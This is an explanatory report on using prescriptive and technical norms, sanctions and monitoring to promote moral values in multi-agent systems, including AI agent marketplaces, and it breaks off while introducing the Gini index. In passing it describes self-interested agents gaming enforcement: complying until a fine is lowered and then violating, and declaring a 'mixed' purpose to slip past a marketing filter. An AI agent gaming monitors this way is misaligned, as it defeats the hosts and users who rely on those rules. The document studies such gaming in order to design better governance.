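# Prescriptive and technical norms as a means of promoting moral values in multi-agent systems

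## What prescriptive and technical norms are, and what is claimed for them

A prescriptive norm is an explicit rule that obliges, forbids or permits some behaviour, such as a traffic law or a term of use on an auction site. Computer scientists use the phrase mostly in the study of multi-agent systems, where several programs, robots or people act in one environment and each one's results depend on what the others do. They first used norms to stop machines from interfering with one another. More recently, some of them have wanted norms to promote moral values too, such as equality or fairness. Montes and Sierra (2022) make the fullest case for this in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, where they write that prescriptive norms "have the potential to act as the main value-promoting mechanism" in such a system. Few people would deny that good rules can do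 some good, but the claim that they could be the main mechanism needs an argument.

### Agents and open systems

The agents in this literature can be very simple. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, require only that an agent have a state and take actions that change that state. They keep the definition minimal so that the difficulty comes from the presence of many agents rather than from how clever each one is. At a crossroads, for example, whether a left turn is safe or causes a collision depends on what the other drivers do. In the usual, slightly richer sense, an agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions in a shared environment.

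An everyday example is the second-hand market that the AI company Anthropic set up among its staff for *Project Deal*, in which software did the haggling. Each participant told Claude, the company's language model, what they had to sell, what they wanted for it and how they liked to negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for that person's agent. The agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers and closed deals in chat channels, and the participants met to hand over the goods. In one week the agents completed 186 transactions worth just over $4,000, according to the payments news site PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

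One company supplied the model behind every agent in that market and wrote every agent's instructions, so it could have changed how they bargained. If strangers join, each with an agent from a different firm, the host can still read the messages and see the deals, but it cannot rewrite an agent or find out why it made an offer. The market is then an open system. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open when its members' internal architecture is not public, its members do not necessarily share an idea of what is good for the whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Other writers define openness by whether agents may come and go at any time. Because members have their own goals, Artikis and Pitt expect that some may fail to follow the rules and others may choose not to.

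Open systems need not be commercial. In *The Uses of Norms*, Singh, Arrott and colleagues describe the software for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million research project. Its requirements covered thousands of participants and tens of thousands of physical resources, including underwater vehicles, with so many independent owners and operators that no single office could program it all. The largest case is still mostly a forecast. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge spontaneously if current trends continue, with transactions too fast and numerous for direct human oversight.

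### Prescriptive norms and conventions

Montes and Sierra define prescriptive norms as obligations, prohibitions and permissions that guide agents' behaviour. These norms may include provisions for monitoring compliance and punishing detected violations. A system designer or a central authority usually imposes them. The host of the second-hand market might oblige a seller's agent to deliver what it sold, forbid it to sell the same lamp twice, and permit a buyer's agent to withdraw an offer until the seller accepts. The host can program some of these rules into the platform so that nobody can break them, but for others it can only watch for violations and punish them.

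An outside agent becomes subject to a system's rules by joining it, so the host can set the terms of entry even though it cannot control how the agent thinks. Singh and colleagues give the example of eBay, whose members agree, among other things, to accept the price that the site announces at the end of an auction.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright analysed the human version of such rules in *On Norms In General*. An authority issues a prescription to certain subjects, announces it so that they know what the authority wants, and attaches a threat of punishment so that they do it. Von Wright observed that no authority issues customs, and nobody needs to write them down.

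Researchers on multi-agent systems usually contrast prescriptive norms with conventions, which are customary patterns of behaviour that spread among agents without anyone imposing them. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, use the philosopher David Lewis's definition. A pattern is a convention in a population if it is common knowledge there that everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. The stock example is walking on the right of the pavement. Neither side is better in itself, but once most people keep right, each further person who joins them bumps into fewer people and anyone who stays on the left is immediately worse off, so a convention of this sort needs no enforcement.

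The same behaviour can be a convention in one place and a prescriptive norm in another, so the two are easy to confuse. A grammar of rules by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom helps to distinguish them. It divides a full rule into five parts: whom it applies to; whether it obliges, forbids or permits; what action or result it concerns; under what conditions it holds; and what happens if it is broken. "Car drivers must keep to the right in the Netherlands, or the police will fine them" has all five. The convention "Pedestrians keep to the right in busy city centres" has no "must" and states no consequence for doing otherwise.

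For someone who cares about moral values, the origin of a rule matters a good deal, because a convention goes wherever the habits and interests of the agents take it. Mellema and colleagues recall that it used to be normal in the Netherlands for women to stay at home without paid work, and that many people came to see this as morally right as well. Nobody had decreed the pattern, so nobody could repeal it. A designer can write a prescriptive norm with a particular value in mind and withdraw it if it does harm. (Whether the designer's values deserve that much power is a fair question, and nothing in the definition answers it.)

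### What makes a norm "technical"

When prescriptive norms apply to software agents, Montes and Sierra call them technical norms. They have the term from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who in 2020 described AI systems as combinations of five building blocks. Older systems of people and machinery, a railway for instance, already contain three:

- technical artifacts, such as trains and signals;
- human agents, who use and operate them;
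- institutions, by which he means the rules that those people follow.

AI systems add two more:

- artificial agents, which differ from ordinary tools because they act autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adapt to them;
- technical norms, which do for artificial agents what institutions do for people.

The same rule, such as "Pay within three days", can be an institution or a technical norm, depending on why it works. A person pays because they understand the rule, expect other people to keep it and perhaps fear the penalty. On van de Poel's view, a program has no intentions, even when it seems to, so its payment cannot be explained in this way. The payment goes out because the rule exists as code and the code runs, which is ultimately an explanation in terms of physical causes.

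Van de Poel concludes that it is probably impossible to design an institution that people always follow, but possible in principle to design one that software always follows. He adds that designers may not want this, since applying a law well often takes some interpretation. His category is also slightly wider than Montes and Sierra's, because it includes norms that artificial agents pick up or develop among themselves.

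Van de Poel held that artificial agents cannot perceive and follow human institutions directly, so somebody has to translate the rules into code first. This part of the account is now dated. The agents in Project Deal worked from written instructions based on conversations with their owners, and a host could give such agents the rules of the market in the same form. The words still change the agents' behaviour through a physical process, but no programmer specified that process line by line, so a norm for a language model offers less certainty than the word "technical" suggests.

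*On Norms In General* uses "technical norms" only for advice about means to an end ("If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it"), which is unrelated to the sense used here. This report covers neither such advice nor engineering standards such as those of the ISO.

### From collisions to moral values

Norms were used for machines before they were meant to promote moral values. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered a building planned at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by its owner. Robots would come and go, so a single programmer could not be responsible for all of them. The robots could negotiate whenever two of them met, or appeal to a central controller, but with many robots the negotiations would be constant and the controller would be overloaded with requests. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed what they called a social law, such as a rule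 that every robot keeps to the right of the path. If each programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to obey it, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

They worked the idea out on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. Their first law sends all robots round one fixed loop that covers the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring square. Their better law assumes that robots can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the fine one, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first, and prescribes a special routine inside each block. If there are only on the order of the square root of *n* robots, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most roughly *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of length *n* takes at most about three times as long as it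 would for a robot alone. The designer does not need to know where any robot is going.

The two laws show that a stricter law makes the other robots easier to predict but leaves each robot fewer moves. In the general model, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, φ), each of which forbids the action *a* in every state where the condition φ holds. A law is useful if it lets every agent plan its way between any two states of special interest, whatever the others do within the law. Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm does so in polynomial time in every case.

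In this work, a law was good if the robots reached their destinations, and moral values played no part. The approach also assumed that every agent would comply, which Artikis and Pitt single out as a weakness for open systems. According to Montes and Sierra, later researchers found ways to revise the rules while a system is running and to check that a set of rules would remain stable as agents adapt. Work on choosing norms for the moral values they support began only around 2018, most notably with Serramià and colleagues.

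It is harder to assume that agents will comply with norms when the norms are meant to promote moral values. A robot that ignores the keep-right law is likely to crash, so its programmer has a reason to respect the law, whereas an agent that skips a tax keeps the money. Rules meant to bring about equality or fairness will often leave somebody worse off, and an agent that looks after its owner's interests has good reason to test whether it can break them.

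### The argument step by step

Montes and Sierra's case for norms has several linked steps. Some can be tested by experiment, and one is a moral choice.

1. **The host of an open system often cannot inspect or rewrite the agents.** This is a plain fact about a given platform, and usually easy to check. It holds for a market that admits all comers and fails for Project Deal.
2. **Norms change which actions are possible and which ones pay.** If the platform has no button for selling the same lamp twice, the action is gone by construction. A fine is another matter. Whether it changes what an agent does depends on its size, on the chance of getting caught, and on whether the agent responds to costs at all, and only observation can settle that.
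3. **Different actions lead the system to different outcomes.** This is empirical too, and hard to work out from an armchair because the choices of many agents combine. Montes and Sierra therefore insist that designers judge a norm's support for a value by the outcomes it brings about. A rule with "fairness" in its title may turn out to do nothing for fairness.
4. **People can judge those outcomes by their values.** Somebody first has to decide what a value means in the setting at hand. In tax policy equality may mean an effective redistribution of wealth, and in a household it may mean an even split of the chores. No experiment makes that decision. Once the designer has made it, scoring an outcome is a matter of measurement.
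5. **So a host who chooses the norms well can promote values without touching the agents.** This follows if the rest is true of the system in question.

The conclusion is that norms *can* promote values. Showing that they should be the *main* means would require comparing them with other means, but Montes and Sierra's worked example, a simulated society that pays taxes, compares one set of norms with another. Their stronger claim, about the potential of norms, rests more on the first step of the argument, that norms are the available tool where the host has no access to the agents.

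To pick good norms in advance, a designer has to foresee what the agents will do under them, and the secrecy that makes norms attractive also makes this harder. Artikis and Pitt include unpredictability in their definition of an open system. Montes and Sierra avoid the problem in the tax example by fixing the agents' behaviour, so that a few always try to evade payment and the rest always pay. They present this as a simplification and expect the best norms to depend on what sorts of agents make up the society.

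The host of a real market can work more slowly, setting a rule, watching the deals, and then amending the rule. To do this, it needs to see what the agents do, but it doesn't need their source code. The argument still holds as a case for constantly revising the rules, although early versions may allow some harm. Van de Poel similarly argued that because AI systems in general adapt, somebody has to keep monitoring and redesigning them.

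### The alternative: values inside the agent

The main alternative is to make values part of each agent's own reasoning. In the approach that Montes and Sierra trace to the computer scientists Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, the agent holds an explicit representation of values and consults it when it picks a plan or decides whether to obey a rule. Montes and Sierra grant that this makes the agent's choices easy to explain, since one can trace an action back to the value behind it. But someone has to encode a great deal of information by hand, and the method requires complete access to the agent's inner workings, which the host of an open market does not have.

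Another advantage is that an agent that can reason about fairness may find the fair thing to do in situations that a norm's author did not foresee. Van de Poel allowed for this possibility, though in 2020 he doubted that anyone could give a machine the ethical sensitivity it would need. He also warned that an agent that learns can drift away from the values its designers gave it, so he suggested that designers might make some technical norms unalterable.

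*Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026) offers some evidence of how much an agent's internals matter. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to find them a better book. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model made more difference to an agent's negotiating results than the instructions did. The instructions were orders to individual agents, not market rules, so the experiment did not test norms. But it suggests that who gets what can depend in good part on the agents' models, which the host of an open market does not choose. Two people could trade under identical rules and get unequal deals because one had the stronger model. A host who thought this unfair could make a rule about it, such as admitting only agents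 of similar strength, but would then need to inspect the agents' internals or test them reliably before admitting them.

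## How a norm changes behaviour: blocking, monitoring and sanctions

A host that cannot inspect or rewrite the agents in its market has to influence them through rules. A rule's effect depends on its wording, whether the platform can block the forbidden act, how much the host finds out afterwards, and how the host responds. Suppose an agent in a second-hand market sells a lamp for $30 and collects the money, but its owner then keeps the lamp.

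### The parts of a norm

A rule against this can use all five parts of the grammar that distinguished keep-right laws from keep-right habits. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, gave the parts names whose initials spell ADICO:

| Part | What it settles | The delivery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the rule addresses | An agent that has sold an item |
| Deontic | Whether it obliges, forbids or permits | must |
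| Aim | The action or result | get the item to the buyer |
| Conditions | When and where it holds | within three days of payment, unless the buyer has agreed to wait, |
| Or else | What follows a violation | or else the host will fine it $60. |

Without the "or else", the sentence is what Crawford and Ostrom call a norm. Without the "must" as well, it describes only a shared strategy, in which agents that have sold an item get it to the buyer within three days. Crawford and Ostrom use "norm" more narrowly than computer scientists do. They also require the consequence in an "or else" to be settled in advance, and a further rule to make someone responsible for applying it, so a buyer's threat to get angry does not count.

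*A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, formalises that further rule as an enforcement norm. When an agent breaks the original norm, the enforcement norm obliges certain agents, called defenders, to carry out the punishments listed in the original norm. A seller can therefore see in advance what it risks, and the defenders' authority has clear limits. The model also includes beneficiaries (here the buyer), rewards, and exceptions, which are situations where an agent that fails to comply is immune from punishment.

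When a computer has to keep track of violations, it also matters when a duty falls due and how a violation can be repaired. A duty without a deadline gives a monitor no violation to record, because a seller that has not delivered may still do so. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (Mellema and Dignum, 2022) illustrates repair with litter on a plaza. Dropping litter violates a norm, and picking it up repairs the violation. A second norm takes effect at the moment of the violation, ends if the agent picks the litter up, and brings a fine only if time runs out first. The paper also labels each violation with the norm, the agent and the time, because some earlier logics had only a single marker for "in violation", which is the same for one month's unpaid rent as for two.

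### Blocking and enforcing

Regimentation makes a violation impossible, while enforcement leaves it possible and attaches consequences to it. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues credit this distinction to Jones and Sergot and call the second approach "regulation". They remark that a rule nobody can break is more like a law of physics than a norm.

Under regimentation, the platform checks each agent's request against a rule and does not carry out requests the rule forbids. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes a working example, a shared knowledge base called AIngram. Agents contribute short pieces of text and subscribe to subjects. When a new piece passes review, the software finds subscribers whose interests are close to it in meaning and then applies a filter. If the contributor has ruled out direct marketing,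 for instance, an agent whose declared purpose is marketing gets no notification.

Johnson tested the filter on 1,000 synthetic pieces of text and 50 agents. Without the filter, the system sent 158 notifications, 78 of which broke a policy. With it, the system sent only the 80 permitted ones. Because the filter is a fixed logical test, this perfect score shows that the code implements the rule, but it is little evidence of how well the rule would work on agents that have a reason to lie. The filter relies on the agent's own declaration of its purpose, and Johnson leaves the detection of lies to other systems, such as audits and reputation scores. An agent can also pass the marketing test without lying if it declares its purpose as "mixed", because the test, as Johnson writes it, stops only agents that declare "marketing".

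Enforcement takes more work. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, set out a process with five jobs, which one authority or several agents can do:

1. A detector notices an action that some norm covers.
2. An evaluator decides whether the action complied and, with the record of past cases in view, which sanction fits, if any.
3. An executor applies the sanction.
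4. A controller watches whether the behaviour changes afterwards.
5. A legislator revises the norms and sanctions in the light of that record.

Yan and colleagues extended a programming language so that agents can do these jobs, and applied it to a production automation system. In their small demonstration program, an agent named Alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If Alice misses the deadline and no emergency excuses the failure, the program creates a fine of 20. A second norm then gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to collect the fine, which a surcharge has raised to 200. If Bob does not act in time, a further sanction requires Bob's removal from the system, but no third norm assigns that task to an agent. A chain of enforcement norms has to end somewhere. On a software platform it can end with an action the host carries out directly, such as closing an account, so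 this kind of enforcement still depends on some regimentation.

Whether a host can block an act depends largely on where the act takes place. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a bank, whose software can refuse to let an account go into overdraft but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The lamp is like the cheque: no code on the platform can make its owner hand it over. The host can, however, redraw the rule around something it does control. If it holds the buyer's $30 until the lamp arrives, it has blocked payment without delivery, even though it still cannot compel delivery. (It now has to decide whom to believe about the lamp's arrival.)

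Blocking also prevents violations that everyone would want to allow. A city can keep cars off a road by closing it or by fining drivers who use it, but an ambulance can get through only if the city relies on fines. *Programming norm-aware agents* describes software that lets an agent break a norm and accept the sanction if compliance would prevent it from achieving an important goal.

### How large a sanction has to be

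In *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski model a self-interested agent that is free to violate a norm and does so when it expects more reward than it would get from complying. Yan and colleagues summarise related work in which the authority observes the system imperfectly, so the agent also weighs the chance that its violation will go undetected.

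The simplest version of this calculation needs three numbers: the gain *g* from a violation, the probability *p* that the host detects it, and the sanction *s*. An agent that complies gains nothing extra. An agent that violates keeps *g* either way and loses *s* with probability *p*, so on average it gains *g* − *ps*. Violation stops being profitable when

*p* × *s* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *s* ≥ *g* / *p*.

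At exact equality the agent has no reason to prefer either course, so a careful host adds a little. The owner who keeps the lamp gains $30, which gives these minimum fines:

| Probability of detection | Smallest fine that removes a gain of $30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30 |
| 0.5 | $60 |
| 0.3 | $100 |
| 0.1 | $300 |

The $60 fine in the delivery rule is therefore enough if the host detects half of all violations. If it detects one in ten, the fine has to be $300. But an agent that owns only $100 cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss at this detection rate is at most $10, and no fine will deter it from taking $30. The host has to detect at least three violations in ten or find something else that the agent can lose.

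One possible sanction is to take money from the agent's owner. Noriega and colleagues argue that where agents merely represent people, the regulations apply to the people, who must bear the consequences. The host could ask each owner for a deposit. It could also suspend the agent, but the severity of this penalty depends on how much the agent would otherwise have taken part, so it is heavy for a busy trader and has no effect on an agent that was about to leave. Suspension also has little effect if the owner can come back the next day under a new name, so the host has to keep track of identities.

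Making a caught seller refund the buyer also helps, because the seller then loses the gain. The fine on top of the refund need only be *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is $30 at a detection rate of 0.5 but still $270 at 0.1.

Regimentation differs from enforcement with a detection probability of 1, because an agent that is certain to be caught can still break the norm and pay the fine. If a collector offers $80 for the lamp after the sale, an owner who faces a certain fine of $60 still gains $20 by breaking the deal. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, assume monitors that miss nothing, and some of their simulated drivers still speed. A driver willing to pay 1 unit to go fast will speed when the fine is 1 and slow down only when it is 2. To prevent violations as reliably as regimentation, a fine would have to exceed every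 gain that any agent could make, and every agent would have to be able to pay it. Even then, it would not stop agents that ignore costs or act by mistake.

Designers sometimes want agents to be free to break a norm and pay the sanction. If a seller who fails to deliver a lamp refunds the buyer's $30 and pays the buyer another $60, the buyer may be happier with the money than with the lamp. Few designers would accept payment in place of compliance with a rule against fraud or physical danger.

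The condition assumes an agent that cares about average results and can estimate *p* fairly well. A cautious agent may comply at a lower fine, and an agent that has never heard of anyone being caught may violate the norm even at a higher one. Some agents do not respond to fines. In Montes and Sierra's tax society, the evaders always try to evade, so the catch rate and fine can recover money but cannot deter evasion. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents built on language models respond to fines, as with the simulated markets in which such models run competing firms.

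### What monitors miss, and whom they accuse wrongly

Writing a large fine into a rule costs little, while better detection costs more, so hosts have an incentive to combine a low probability of detection *p* with a large sanction *s*. The $100 purse example shows one limit of this policy. Another is that monitors can miss violations and flag agents that complied.

A platform's logs record payments and messages, but not whether a lamp changed hands. When a monitor cannot detect an act, designers can change the norm to require something it can detect. Dell'Anna and colleagues point to work on "norm approximation", which replaces a norm with a similar one chosen so that an imperfect monitor can detect as many violations as possible. In the market, "deliver the lamp within three days" might become "obtain the buyer's confirmation within three days", which the host can check automatically. But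 a dishonest buyer can then refuse to confirm and keep both the lamp and the refund, while an honest seller is fined.

False accusations weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Let *q* be the probability that the host punishes an agent that complied. Compliance now costs *qs* on average, so what deters is the *difference* in risk:

(*p* − *q*) × *s* ≥ *g*.

With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, the smallest fine that removes the $30 gain rises from $60 to $75. An honest seller then loses an average of $7.50 per sale, a quarter of the lamp's price, and may reasonably leave the market. If *q* comes close to *p*, no fine works, because sellers who obey the rule are fined almost as often as those who break it.

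When violations are rare, most accusations can be wrong even if the monitor's error rate is small. Suppose that 10 sellers in 1,000 cheat, and that a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the 990 honest ones. It flags about 29 sellers, of whom about 20 did nothing wrong. Making the monitor more sensitive would catch the tenth cheat but also flag more honest sellers. Asking flagged sellers for proof of postage before fining them adds a step for the host but prevents many wrongful fines.

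Better sensors would not settle why an agent broke a norm. A seller may miss a deadline because the courier lost the lamp, because the seller kept it, or because the seller had a good reason to disobey. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates three tasks: monitoring agents' observable behaviour, assessing the type of disobedience, and sending each type to its own enforcement procedure. The governing side still works only from what it can observe, so in an open system it will often have to guess an agent's reasons.

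### When a fine makes matters worse

By the deterrence condition, a fine that is too small has no effect, but among people it can make violations more common. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose to about twice its earlier level at those centres, but not at the other four. It stayed at the new level after the six centres dropped the fine about three months later.

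Gneezy and Rustichini discuss two explanations, which have different consequences for software. One is that parents had regarded punctuality as something they owed the staff, and the fine turned lateness into a service with a price. An agent that only maximises its expected earnings has no sense of obligation to lose, so the effect should not occur in it. It could still occur in the people who instruct the agents. An owner who would have been ashamed to keep the lamp may tell the agent to treat the $60 as a cost of business. The study does not show whether the effect would occur in an agent built on a language model, which has learned from human writing how people talk about fines and duties.

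The other explanation is that the fine removed parents' uncertainty about the penalty. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen if they were often late, and the centre might have expelled the child. Afterwards they knew that the penalty was ten shekels. A program that only weighs gains and losses could react in the same way. Suppose it would gain $30 from a violation but believes there is a 50% chance of a ban that would cost it $200. Its expected loss from the ban is $100, so it complies. If the host then announces that the penalty is a $20 fine, the program violates the norm at once. A host that replaces a vague threat with a fixed fine should therefore check that the fine is high enough to deter violations.

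### Revising sanctions while the system runs

In practice the host rarely knows *g*, which differs from agent to agent, and *p* can fall as agents learn where the monitor fails to detect violations. The host can start with a guess and correct it. Dell'Anna and colleagues automated the correction in their traffic simulation, a two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars and, some of the time, a stationary car in the outer lane. A norm set a speed limit, enforced by a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. Of the four types of driver, the rich would pay up to 2 units to go fast, the middle class up to 1, and the poor nothing, while cautious drivers preferred to go slowly. With equal numbers of each type, 75 per cent of drivers have a reason to speed when there is no fine, and the share falls to 50, 25 and 0 per cent as the fine rises to 1, 2 and 3 units.

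The aim was to keep trips short and few cars at a standstill, and compliance mattered only as a means to that. The software watched the road and learned, for each combination of traffic density and obstacle, how often the road met both goals when drivers obeyed and when they did not. The overall success rate is a weighted average:

P(goals) = P(goals | obey) × P(obey) + P(goals | violate) × P(violate).

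The software can use this to calculate how much the violation rate needs to change. Suppose the road meets its goals 80 per cent of the time under obedience and 40 per cent under violation, and half the drivers violate. The success rate is then 60 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, violations must fall to 25 per cent, so in the mixed population the software would raise the fine from 1 to 2. A cruder method in the same paper determines only whether more or less obedience would help, then moves to the nearest untried fine in that direction.

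Four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions make 256 combinations. On average, the method that estimates the size of the required change found a combination that met the target in 4.98 search steps, and the cruder method did so in 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the traffic data averaged 92.39 steps, but one of them raised that average by taking 209. The best of the three took about 31, so a fairer summary is that using the data cut the search to about a sixth.

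One result shows that a fine can work better when it doesn't end all violations. With a very low speed limit (3 metres per second) and a mostly cautious population, only 10 of the 256 combinations met the target, and all 10 left some drivers speeding in at least three of the four traffic conditions. The limit was probably too strict, and a mild fine compensated by letting some drivers ignore it. A host that monitored only the violation rate would have raised the fine and made the traffic worse.

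The software in the experiment had advantages that the host of an open market lacks. It had data on what each type of driver would pay, its monitors were perfect, and the drivers' preferences never changed. In the journal version, *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz used an estimate of the agents' preferences. Strategic agents could still distort such an estimate. If sellers know that the host lowers a fine once everyone complies, they can comply until the fine drops and then break the norm.

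### Agents that learn from rewards

Many programs never calculate *g* − *ps*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. A designer who controls the training can add a reward for ethical behaviour to the ordinary reward. If the added reward is too small, it will not change the policy the program learns, just as a small fine does not deter a rich driver.

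*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate a large enough addition to the reward. In its example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Its ordinary reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every step before that. Its ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent, which violates the norm, and +1 for using the bin, which is praiseworthy. Training multiplies the ethical reward by a weight *w* and adds it to the ordinary reward.

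Three policies are best for some value of *w*. Their expected rewards are small because a reward counts for less the later it comes.

| Policy | Ordinary reward | Ethical reward | Total at *w* = 5 | Total at *w* = 6 | Total at *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Never hits anyone, but earns only half the praise | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.39 |
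| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.03 | 2.51 |

To find the weight, the algorithm first computes all the policies that are best for some positive *w*. It then picks out the most ethical of them and the runner-up in ethical reward, and finds the weight at which their totals are equal:

*w* = (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7.

At any weight above 7, the only optimal policy is to use the bin. The comparison with the runner-up is essential. A designer who compared the bin only with reckless throwing would find that the bin wins from about 5.5 upwards, set the weight at 5.6, and get an agent that hurts nobody and often leaves the bin unused. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent with the weight at 7.1, and its rewards settled at those of the bin policy in fewer than 1,500 rounds. (They call the middle policy "Regimented", but nothing blocks the agent from throwing;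 it simply earns more by holding back.)

The formula has the same structure as *g*/*p*. The numerator is what the agent gives up by behaving well, and the denominator is how strongly the ethical signal separates good behaviour from the next best. If the training software detected only half of the trips to the bin, the difference of 0.12 would shrink to 0.06 and the weight would have to exceed 14, just as a fine must double when the detection rate halves. An excessive weight does no harm in this example, since an agent that behaves well never incurs the penalty. An excessive fine is also harmless as long as the host never accuses anyone falsely.

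The host of an open market cannot use the method directly, because strangers train their own agents. A fine influences such an agent only if its owner has trained it to value money. The guarantee also assumes that some policy both breaks no norm and earns the most praise possible. Without that assumption, adding up the two parts of the ethical reward could let an agent make enough trips to the bin to offset hitting somebody. The example also has only one learning agent, alongside another whose behaviour is fixed. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the approach to several agents that learn together. A later paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, covers several values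 at once. In that paper, a simulated car learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks the values.

A fixed weight also works on averages. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) explains that average reward and average violations cannot show whether training has made every run acceptable or only the mean. An average of one violation per run may mean one in every run, or ten in every tenth run and none in the others, and people may judge those two records very differently. This problem arises wherever even the best available policy leaves some violations. It does not arise for the agent with the garbage, because penalties cannot cancel one another out, so an average of zero means no violations in any run.

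## What it means for a norm to promote a value

A host can set a fine high enough to make every agent pay its taxes without knowing whether the taxes make the society more equal. To find out, it must measure equality among these agents. Montes and Sierra replace the value with a concrete goal, turn the goal into a formula that scores states of the system, and give the norms the score of the state they lead to.

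### From a value to a goal

Montes and Sierra take their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz describes values as beliefs tied to feeling that refer to desirable goals that motivate people to act. In *Basic Human Values*, he identifies ten value orientations that people in all cultures recognise, and places his theory in a tradition that treats values as criteria for judging actions, people and events. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals in 82 countries differed a good deal in which values they put first, but that the average rankings of most groups were similar.

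In this theory, a value such as equality is abstract and not tied to any particular situation. Its goal differs from one setting to another, so equality has one goal in tax policy and another in housework. Values also have a general purpose, which according to Schwartz is to help people meet their biological needs as individuals, coordinate with one another, and keep their groups alive and well.

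A goal "grounds" a value in a particular setting if it stands for the value there. For instance, the host of the second-hand market might ground honesty as the share of sold items that reach their buyers.

Montes and Sierra formalize only the goal, for three reasons. A designer can measure how far a system has met a goal, but not how far it has met equality in the abstract. The purpose applies little to software, which faces no evolutionary pressure to survive. And a fixed goal leaves the meaning of the value entirely to the designer, so the agents do not have to work out what equality requires.

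That last feature suits an open system, whose host cannot rely on strangers' programs to interpret "equality" as it does. It also means that the norms will contain any mistake in the designer's interpretation. Leaving out the value's purpose makes such a mistake harder to notice. If people care about equality partly because it keeps a group alive and well, a society in which everyone is equally starving defeats that purpose even though it meets the goal of equality.

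### States, transitions and scores

The formal model begins with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a set of transitions *T*. A state records everything about the system at one moment, such as what each agent owns. An action is what all the agents do at once, and a transition (*s*, *a*, *s*′) means that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A path is a chain of transitions from the initial state, and its last state is its outcome.

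Each norm regulates one aspect of the transitions. In a tax system, one norm may set the rates and another may divide the proceeds. Norms have numerical parameters that the designer sets. A normative system *N* is a set of norms with every parameter set, so flat taxes of 20 and 30 per cent are different normative systems. Once *N* is in force, only some of the original transitions, and therefore only some of the paths, remain possible. The agents still choose among their remaining actions, and chance may also affect which path the system follows.

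The definition can treat a tax as a restriction because agents in the unregulated version of Montes and Sierra's society may exchange money as they see fit. The transfers that make up the tax are already possible there, and the norms rule out the rest. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines the effect of a norm more loosely and lets it create new transitions and states.

The designer then writes, for each value *v*, a semantics function *f*ᵥ that gives every state a score between −1 and +1. A state that strongly opposes the value scores near −1, a neutral one near 0, and one that strongly promotes it near +1. Because the range is the same for every value, the designer can compare scores across values or combine several into one with another function.

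The alignment of a normative system with a value is the expected score of the outcome:

Algn(*N*, *v*) = E[ *f*ᵥ(outcome of a path under *N*) ].

E is the average over all paths the system might take under *N*, weighted by their probability. In practice, the designer simulates many runs of a fixed length and averages the scores of their final states. The difference between two normative systems' alignment scores shows how much better aligned one is than the other.

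### Four agents and a tax

For equality of wealth, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It adds up the differences between every agent's wealth and every other's, and divides by an amount that depends on the number of agents *n* and their average wealth *m*:

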